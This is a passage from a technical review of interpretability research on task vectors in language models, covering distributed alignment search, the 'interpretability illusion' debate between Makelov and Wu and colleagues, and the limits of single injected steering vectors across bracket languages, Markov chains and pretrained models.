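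At the last layer, the prediction accounts for 0.86 of what the task and current symbol leave unexplained in the hidden state. Yan and colleagues overstate this by describing it as 0.86 of the residual stream. The figure is also bound to be high at this layer, because the model computes its output scores directly from the last state.

This change explains why the state stops being a simple sum of a task part and a token part. In a Markov chain, the task sets the transition table and the current symbol picks the row, so a state that contains the prediction has to depend on the combination of the two. With dice, the current roll doesn't affect the next one, and the interaction between task and token stayed small. In regression, the prediction multiplies the task's weights by the current input, and the interaction rose from almost nothing at layer 6 to 12 per cent at layer 14 of 16.

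The trained Markov model does not follow the two-MLP construction exactly. In the construction, the lookup step replaces the task and token vectors with the prediction, so neither vector would help explain the hidden state after that step. In the trained model, both vectors still help explain it at the last layer, alongside the prediction.

Edits stop being selective at layer 5. Suppressing the directions that novel tasks depend on removed at most 17 per cent of the gain on common tasks at layers 1 to 4, but about 113 per cent at layer 5. Once the state holds the next prediction, an edit to it can damage every task, however the model inferred it.

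Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern on the question-and-answer persona prompts. Yan and colleagues gave the model example questions with a psychopath's answers, followed by one of 12 new questions. At layer 12, the states for all 12 questions moved towards the same point as the number of examples grew. At layer 32, the last layer, they split into two groups according to whether the persona would answer "Yes" or "No". Because the persona was always the same, a task vector estimated at layer 32 would partly depend on which questions were used.

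## When a subspace edit works through an unused pathway

If an edit along some direction changes the output as intended, the later layers can respond to that direction. They may not do so in ordinary runs, because the edit may create a state the model never reaches by itself. This risk is greatest when researchers find a subspace by searching for one whose edits work.

### Distributed alignment search

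In 2023 Geiger and colleagues introduced a widely used search of this kind, distributed alignment search (DAS). It looks for the part of a hidden state that holds one variable, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. The search has four steps:

1. Run the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and record the state at the same place in both runs.
2. Rotate both states with a trainable matrix.
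3. Replace the first few rotated coordinates of the base state with those of the source, rotate back, and let the base run finish.
4. Adjust the matrix by gradient descent until the output is what it should be if only the chosen variable had changed.

Steps 2 and 3 together perform the transplant from the worked example, h + P(h_source − h), except that P is learned. The usual metric is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted output. When this accuracy is high on new inputs, researchers usually conclude that the subspace encodes the variable.

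### A direction made of two useless halves

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a very small network to show why this conclusion may not follow. The network maps an input x to three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), then sums them using the output weights (0, 2, 1). The output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x, so the network copies its input.

The third unit does all the work. The first unit varies with the input, but its output weight is zero. The second has a large output weight but is always silent. Here is what happens when we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

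| What the patch replaces | Edited state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the patch acts along the diagonal, where the two states have coordinates 1/√2 and 5/√2. It multiplies their difference, 4/√2, by the diagonal direction and adds the result, (2, 2, 0). This activates the second unit for the first time, and the unit's weight of 2 raises the output by 4.

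This effect requires both units, because the first differs between the two runs and the second affects the output. A patch along a single line through both has to move them together. If the direction makes an angle a with the first unit's axis, the second unit moves by 4·cos a·sin a, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the most effective mixture of these two units would therefore find this diagonal.

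### An MLP that the task doesn't need

To find a real case, Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already traced how it does this. At the last token, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8, which sits between the two groups, contributes very little.

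DAS still found a direction among that MLP's 3,072 hidden units that partly switched the answer. The researchers tested it on names, objects, places and a sentence template that the search had not used. The middle column of the table shows what percentage of the correct name's lead over the wrong name the patch removes. Above 100 per cent, the wrong name leads on average.

| What the patch replaces | Lead removed | Predictions switched |
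|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The correct name usually leads by about 3.5 in log-odds, or 33 to 1. Removing 46.7 per cent of the log-odds lead leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1, so few predictions switch.

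The results in the first three rows resemble those from the small network. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer, but patching one direction inside it weakens that answer considerably. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later computation. Roughly half of the found direction lies in these dimensions, and removing that half eliminates most of the effect. That half also separates the two name orders much better than the other half.

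DAS can find directions that the model does use. In the residual stream, the direction it finds keeps most of its effect after the same treatment. Its cosine similarity is 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Of all the heads and MLPs, only the four signal-writing heads write different amounts along the DAS direction for the two name orders.

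Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of the network. The MLP's input weights bring in whatever the residual stream contains, including the signal, and its output weights can produce almost any vector, including one that the later heads read, so what the MLP learned hardly matters. To test this, they gave an MLP random weights, trained a direction in it, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the correct name's lead even more than the original direction had.

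A larger subspace doesn't solve the problem. With 100 dimensions in the real MLP, the patch removed 62 per cent of the lead. When the researchers split every direction into its ignored and readable parts and patched all 200 parts, the patch removed only 17 per cent. In the residual stream, the same procedure changed the figure only from 190 to 200 per cent.

### Changing a fact where no fact is stored

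The second case uses GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching along one MLP direction, trained separately for each pair, often made the model give the other fact's answer. Patching the whole MLP, or only the readable part of the direction, had almost no effect.

This may explain why ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues had observed. ROME adds a simple matrix to one MLP's output weights. Makelov and colleagues found that in layers 20 to 35, a patch-like edit along a single direction closely approximates ROME. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, with a maximum of 1. Without the ignored part of the direction, every score was below 0.001, so an edit can evidently change a fact at a layer that plays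 no part in recalling it.

### Error or distributed representation?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a model's inputs produce states in only part of the available space, and that this part need not line up with the directions that later weights read. On this view, even a good direction will usually have a component that those weights don't read.

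Wu and colleagues use the third unit of the small network as their example. The output weights read only the direction (0, 2, 1), so (0, 0, 1) splits into a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). They report that patching along the readable part gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the unit responsible for the output.

The 1.8 comes from using a vector of length 0.45 in a formula that requires length 1. With the correct length, the edited state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. (Correcting the length doesn't make the drop larger in this example, contrary to a footnote in the reply.) The test still fails, but now because the diagonal has the same readable direction and also scores 5, so the test can't distinguish the diagonal from the third unit. This happens because the example has only one output. GPT-2's MLP has 768 readable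 dimensions, so the test is more informative there.

The reply is stronger on the experiments. Wu and colleagues consider a patch that switches 4.2 per cent of predictions to have found nothing, since the model gets 91.6 per cent of the sentences right. They add that the other measure can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes half of the lead but still leaves the right name ahead. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because models spread such signals over several components. Four heads write this signal, so we should not expect patching any single component to switch the answer.

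The facts experiment has a more basic weakness, which is that each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on that same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that this only finds a way to return the source's answer, and that a proper test needs many training examples and separate test examples. They also repeated the search for name order and got about 70 per cent accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP. So the two groups agree on where GPT-2 Small holds this information but disagree about how to describe the weak effect in the MLP.

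Makelov, Lange, Geiger et al. (2024) kept the word "illusion" in the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They added that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset, which is close to one of the criticisms in the reply.

The remaining dispute is whether a subspace like the one in the MLP is an error or a legitimate distributed representation. The small network can't settle it. Suppose we describe its hidden state by coordinates along three other perpendicular directions:

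- (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the input to the output.
- (−1, 1, −2)/√6 varies with the input but has no effect.
- (−1, 1, 1)/√3 has an effect but is always silent.

The diagonal now has the role that the third unit had before, and the network computes the same thing. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but their argument depends on treating attention heads and MLPs as meaningful units, which a change of coordinates must not mix. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components takes part in the task through contributions that happen to cancel. Wu and colleagues reply that such subspaces are part of how networks work and that interpretability methods should be able to discover them.

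The choice of description makes little difference to someone who only wants to control the output, but it matters for the claim that a model encodes its task in a certain subspace. For that claim, the experiment with random weights counts heavily against the generous reading, because a direction that exists regardless of what the MLP has learned can't be evidence of what it learned.

### States the model never produces

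Every state in an ordinary run of the small network has the form (x, 0, x), so the state (3, 2, 1) produced by the diagonal edit never occurs. Rejecting all such states would rule out this misleading edit, but it would also rule out the correct edit, patching the third unit, which gives (1, 0, 5). Choosing the edit that lands closest to an ordinary state would select the misleading one, because its distance from the nearest ordinary state is 2.45, compared with 2.83 for the correct edit.

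*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) shows that common interventions often move states away from those the model naturally produces, and it classifies these departures by their effects. Some are harmless because later layers ignore them, while others are "pernicious" because they activate hidden pathways. The paper also adapts a training loss that keeps edited states closer to natural ones, which makes pernicious departures less likely but doesn't rule them out.

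By this standard, setting the coefficients in the dice and Markov models is one of the safer edits. A target inside the triangle is unusual late in a sequence, but hidden states in these models pass through the interior early on, while the models are still inferring the task. Over-subtraction is riskier because it can push states outside the triangle, which ordinary contexts on familiar tasks would not do. The damage then reflects both how the later layers respond to an unfamiliar state and how much they depend on the task plane.

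### Maps that are too flexible

DAS can only rotate a state before swapping coordinates. A more flexible map can make a swap succeed even if the model has not yet computed the variable. Suppose a layer holds two bits, and a later layer outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A map could replace each pair with whether the bits differ and the value of the second bit. This loses no information, so the map is reversible.

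| | Original bits | Re-described |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Source | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Base with the first number swapped | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The later layer receives (1, 1) and outputs 0, as it would for the source. This works for every pair of inputs, so the swap scores 100 per cent. The layer holds only the raw bits, and the map compares them, but the score would seem to show that the layer stores whether the bits differ.

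Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove much more generally that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted, under fairly mild assumptions. They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, which can't do the task with the two names, and reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on it. The less restricted the map, the less evidence a successful swap therefore provides. Linear maps are far more restricted, but the MLP with random weights shows that the problem can still occur with them.

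### What the controls can detect

Tang and colleagues cite the risk of such illusions as a reason for their controls in Llama 3 8B. They argue that their subspace comes from a theory rather than an open-ended search, and that patching the complement and other subspaces of equal dimension guards against effects caused only by the edit's size. These controls answer that objection, but each misses other failures.

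A complement patch replaces everything outside the subspace. If this restores the behaviour just as well, the chosen subspace is unnecessary, but the test can't detect an unused pathway. In the small network, patching everything except the diagonal gives (3, −2, 5), with an output of 1. Patching everything except the third unit also gives an output of 1. In any linear network, the effects of a patch and its complement add up to the effect of patching the whole state, so if a direction produces the full effect, its complement has no effect. The 0 per cent recovery outside Tang's subspace is therefore compatible with both a direction the model normally uses and one that works through an unused pathway.

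A matched-rank control tests whether any subspace of the same size would work as well. Random directions are a weak baseline, and they can't expose a misleading direction that a search selected because it is unusual. Detecting such a direction requires repeating the whole search somewhere the model can't be using the variable, such as an MLP with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, its success elsewhere is weak evidence that the model uses the variable. Tang's subspaces fitted to unrelated relations are an intermediate control, because they repeat the procedure on different answers.

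Wrong-vertex controls kept the task plane but misplaced its corners. They rule out edits that work regardless of the mixture requested, but they would not reveal the problem with the diagonal, because positions along it also have a consistent meaning. Setting the diagonal's coordinate to the value for x = 2, 3 or 4 gives an output of 2, 3 or 4 respectively, so mislabelling those positions would produce wrong outputs, as it does in the real task plane.

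The best protection against silent directions is to estimate the subspace without using the effect of the edit. In the small network, the average state for x = 5 minus the average for x = 1 is (4, 0, 4). The second unit is zero in every ordinary state, so it is also zero in any average of them. Patching along this difference gives (5, 0, 5), a state the network does produce. Yan and colleagues' task vectors are averages of this kind. Tang's procedure is partly protected because it builds its directions from recorded states, although it also uses the correct answers. Averaging does not protect against features that merely accompany the task, such as the extra sixes from a loaded die.

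This protection doesn't cover the directions outside the task plane that Yan and colleagues suppressed, because they found those directions by gradient ascent on the loss. Suppressing a direction can also change the output through a silent unit. For example, removing the diagonal component of (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0 even though the third unit is unchanged. Random directions would rarely have this effect, so the random control doesn't rule out that the suppression worked this way.

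Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where nearly all the task edits take place. Everything that earlier layers have written at a position passes through it, so no component can bypass the patch there. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because everything in the small network also passes through its three hidden units. A more direct check is to find which components write to the subspace in unedited runs and which later ones read it. Hu and colleagues did part of this for addition by tracing the information their three heads carry about the added number back to the answers in the examples.

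## Tasks that a fixed task subspace does not capture

A subspace edit can work only if the model represents the task along a few directions that stay the same throughout the prompt. This is impossible for some data, and pretrained models sometimes spread a task over several token positions.

### A language of hidden brackets

Yan and colleagues built a fourth artificial world to find where their account breaks down. Each task is a string of 20 brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. There are 16,796 such strings. To make a sequence, the researchers draw 192 random symbols and go through them from left to right, replacing each with the next bracket of the string with probability 1/4. For the shorter string (()()), with 0 and 1 as background symbols, a sequence might start like this:

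0 1 ( 0 ( 1 1 ) 0 1 )

Unlike in the other three worlds, the prediction depends on earlier brackets as well as on the task and the current symbol. In (()()), another opening bracket follows the first opening bracket, but a closing bracket follows the second. The model has to keep track of the brackets so far, however many background symbols lie between them.

The number of unmatched opening brackets can be too coarse a summary of the string so far. Suppose the only tasks are (())() and ()(()). After three brackets, both strings have one unmatched opening bracket, but the next bracket is closing in the first string and opening in the second.

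Yan and colleagues grouped the trained model's hidden states by the count and by the full history, for histories of 7 to 18 brackets. The count left 58 to 84 per cent of the variation unexplained, depending on the layer, while the full history left about 3 per cent. In the last layer, two directions were enough to recover the history. After seven brackets, when the count has only four possible values, a small classifier using only those two coordinates picked the right history out of 35 with 98.6 per cent accuracy.

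So a low-dimensional subspace exists here, but it encodes a history rather than a choice among tasks. The state moves with every new bracket and never settles at a corner. Averaging over late positions doesn't help, because the string usually ends after about 80 tokens, after which the task doesn't affect the prediction. To switch the model to another string midway, an edit would have to supply a new history as well as a new task.

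Yan and colleagues conclude that this language has no compact summary, but that depends on the training strings. If all 16,796 are equally likely, a model can predict the next bracket from the count and the number of brackets remaining, because these determine how many ways the string can be completed. It doesn't need to store the full history. The full history matters when some strings are missing from training, as in the two-string example.

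In another measurement, the task and the last three brackets leave nearly all the variation unexplained at some points in the string. This is hard to reconcile with the 3 per cent, because the task already fixes the full history at any given point.

### Markov chains with a longer memory

In a Markov chain of order w, the next symbol depends on the last w symbols. The chains in the earlier experiments had order 1. Yan and colleagues also trained models on chains up to order 5 with eight symbols, and up to order 10 with two. They measured how much of the variation in a middle layer remained unexplained at the end of the context:

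| Symbols | Order w | Given task and current symbol | Given task and last w symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Including enough recent symbols in the analysis explains most of the variation that the current symbol alone does not. If the analysis used only the current symbol, these models would appear to have no stable task representation. The task and the recent symbols contribute almost separately, except at orders 3 and 5 with two symbols, where their interaction accounts for a fifth of the explained variation.

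Part of the improvement may come simply from dividing the states into small groups. Eight symbols give 32,768 possible windows of length 5, so many groups could contain very few states, and a group with a single state has no variation left to explain. Repeating the calculation with shuffled windows would show how large this effect is.

The coefficients still followed the posterior at orders 1 to 3, the only orders tested. Their average Hellinger distance from the posterior, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.66 for random coefficients. At order 3 the best layer was one layer deeper, presumably because the statistics take longer to compute.

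Models of higher-order chains also needed fewer rare tasks to stop relying on memorised ones. With eight symbols, models switched to extrapolative learning at about 360 rare tasks for order 1, 70 for order 2 and 10 for order 3. This is consistent with the counting theorem, since an order-3 table has 3,584 free probabilities and an order-1 table has only 56.

The evidence for separate subspaces is weaker at higher orders than it appears. Deleting the most damaging direction outside the task subspace raised the loss on novel tasks by 0.28 at order 3, nine times as much as at order 1. But even before the edit, the loss on these tasks at orders 2 and 3 was close to that of guessing among eight symbols. The model had learned little from the context, so the edit had little to remove and mainly made the model's guesses worse.

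These higher-order edits all suppressed directions rather than setting the task coefficients. Setting the coefficients should be harder than at order 1, because the orthogonal remainder would have to preserve the last w symbols instead of just the last one.

### One answer with several parts

In pretrained models, a single vector can fail because different parts of an answer need different instructions. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) repeated the whole-state patch of 2023 on Llama 3 8B with a much wider range of tasks. The study turned 3,096 instructions from the Alpaca dataset into tasks with at least 30 examples each, and used another language model to score the answers from 0 to 10.

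Patching worked best at layer 15, but even there the average correctness score was below 3. The patched model could sort phrases into topics and turn sentences into commands. When the task was to label the parts of speech in a sentence, it only repeated the sentence, although it could label the words when given examples.

To investigate such failures, Tikhonov and colleagues had the model convert descriptions of cars into records of this form:

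{"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}

One method patched in a single state at the arrow before the record. The other patched in a new state at each step, taken from the matching point in an example record for a different car. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 cases:

| Next token | No patch | One state at the arrow | A state at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
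| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single state had almost no effect. The results for the field names are weak evidence for separate task vectors, because the names are the same in every record and the copied state may contain the next name. The results for the values are more convincing, because a state from the record of a green car in Berlin helped the model produce "red" and "Sydney". The state apparently carried an operation such as "give the colour" rather than the answer.

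A task subspace estimated at the arrow would miss these operations. An edit for this kind of task would need different coefficients at each step of the answer, and perhaps a different subspace.

### Information spread over the examples

A rule can also be spread over the examples in the prompt. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, compared knowledge tasks, such as naming capitals, with categorisation tasks whose rule the model has to work out from the examples. In one of these, strings of more than five characters are labelled 1 and shorter ones 0, so no single example reveals the cut-off. A prompt might read "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. dog is".

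They tested two kinds of patch. The first copied the state at the final "is" into a prompt without examples, much as in 2023. The second copied the states at all the examples' answers, which they call local task vectors, into a prompt with different examples and random labels. They also averaged the states over many prompts, or over the answer positions within one prompt.

The figures below are averages of their best accuracies in LLaMA 7B, over five knowledge tasks and five categorisation tests:

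| What the patch copies | Knowledge | Categorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with ordinary examples | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Final state from one prompt | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Final state, averaged over prompts | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Answer states from one prompt | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Answer states, averaged over prompts | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Answer states, averaged over positions | 0.00 | 0.49 |

Averaging over prompts helped on knowledge tasks, but on categorisation it did not help the final state and slightly reduced the benefit of the answer states. Zheng and colleagues suggest that in knowledge tasks the answer states become more alike in later layers and merge into one task vector, while in categorisation each holds a different piece of the rule. The results of deleting answer states fit this explanation, since accuracy on capitals held up until all of them were deleted, while accuracy on categorisation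 fell gradually with each deletion.

The drop to zero accuracy in the last row of the table is harder to explain. If the answer states in a knowledge task all carried the same information, their average should carry it too. The states may still differ too much in the early layers, where this patch works best.

The two patches also went into different prompts. The answer states went into a prompt with random labels, which shows the model that the answer is 0 or 1, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The final state went into a prompt without examples, where the model often produced neither label when the patch failed. This difference may explain some of the answer states' advantage on categorisation. Patching the final state into the prompt with random labels would make the comparison fairer.

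The pattern has exceptions. When Vicuna-7B classified points in a plane, its accuracy was 0.80 with the averaged final state, 0.57 with the answer states from one prompt, and about 0.57 with ordinary examples.

### What a single injected vector can express

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes a mathematical limit on single vectors. The theory covers simplified transformers, without the softmax in attention, that solve regression problems. In these models a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples, and injecting it has the same effect as adding one example with some input a and output b. From that example, the model predicts

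b(a·x)

for a new input x, up to a constant factor. Every prediction is therefore a multiple of b.

This rules out most two-way mappings, in which x should give y and y should give x. Both x and y would have to be multiples of b, so y = cx and x = cy for some number c. Then c² = 1, so the model could only copy its input (y = x) or reverse its sign (y = −x).

The researchers tested this limit on LLaMA 7B with tasks that mix two directions, for example "a → A, B → b, c → C". They patched the state at the final arrow into a prompt without examples:

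| Task | Forward, patched | Reverse, patched | Both ways, patched | Both ways, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| English to French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Present to gerund | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Singular to plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The theory allows only two exceptions, copying and antonyms, provided the model represents antonyms as opposite vectors. On the case task, the patched model usually produced the right letter but did not reliably produce the right case.

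The failures are real, but I doubt the theory explains them. Taken literally, it would also rule out naming capitals, because every country would produce a multiple of the same output. Patching works for capitals because the later layers already encode them, and the patch only has to trigger their retrieval. In the small Markov models, too, a single task vector selects a rule whose result depends on the current symbol. The limit may therefore be which rules the later layers can apply, rather than the number of vectors.

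Adding more vectors helped only slightly. In LLaMA 13B, with four examples in the prompt, accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2 per cent without patching and 70.4 per cent with a vector patched into the last arrow. Patching a different vector into every arrow raised it to 72.5 per cent.

Mixing the two one-way vectors would not solve the problem either, because an equal mixture of "make upper case" and "make lower case" should split the probability between two answers for every letter. Swapping the case requires all the weight on "make upper case" for "a" and all of it on "make lower case" for "A", so it needs either its own task vector or coefficients that depend on the input.

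### How often injected vectors work across models

Most of the methods described so far were developed on a few models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tried two of the methods, function vectors and the whole-state patch of 2023, on 11 word tasks such as antonyms, capitals and translation.

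For each pair of a model and a task, they compared the best accuracy without examples in the prompt with the accuracy from five examples. The table gives the percentage of pairs that reached each level:

| Method | Half of five-example accuracy | Three-quarters | Nine-tenths | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, after a search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
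| Whole-state patch | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues took the best result over all layers. For function vectors, they also searched over the number of attention heads and the strength of the vector, using the same 50 test words they used for the final score.

The failures had no simple pattern. Function vectors worked poorly for translation from English in many models. Instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions with function vectors but worse with whole-state patches. Whole-state patches worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, whereas 10 were enough in the original work on GPT-J.

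Only some of these problems should affect edits that set coefficients. A function vector can be too weak or too strong, and the large improvement after the search suggests that this was often part of the problem. Setting the coefficients avoids this because the task vectors already have the scale of the model's own states. It also doesn't require choosing heads, and unlike the whole-state patch, it keeps the orthogonal remainder.

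Other causes of failure would carry over to edits with coefficients. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and these edits also depend on choosing the right one. If later layers do not respond to the task information at a single position, a more precise edit at that position will not help. Some models may not form a clean task vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* found that the vectors stayed noisy in small transformers trained from scratch, and proposes a training method that encourages task vectors to form.

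Transplants succeeded in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so preserving the remainder can work in pretrained models, but two models are too few to outweigh these results. The most informative test would be to set the coefficients in models where function vectors fail. If that worked, it would suggest that function vectors fail there because of the vector's strength or the choice of heads; otherwise, it would suggest that the task information is elsewhere.
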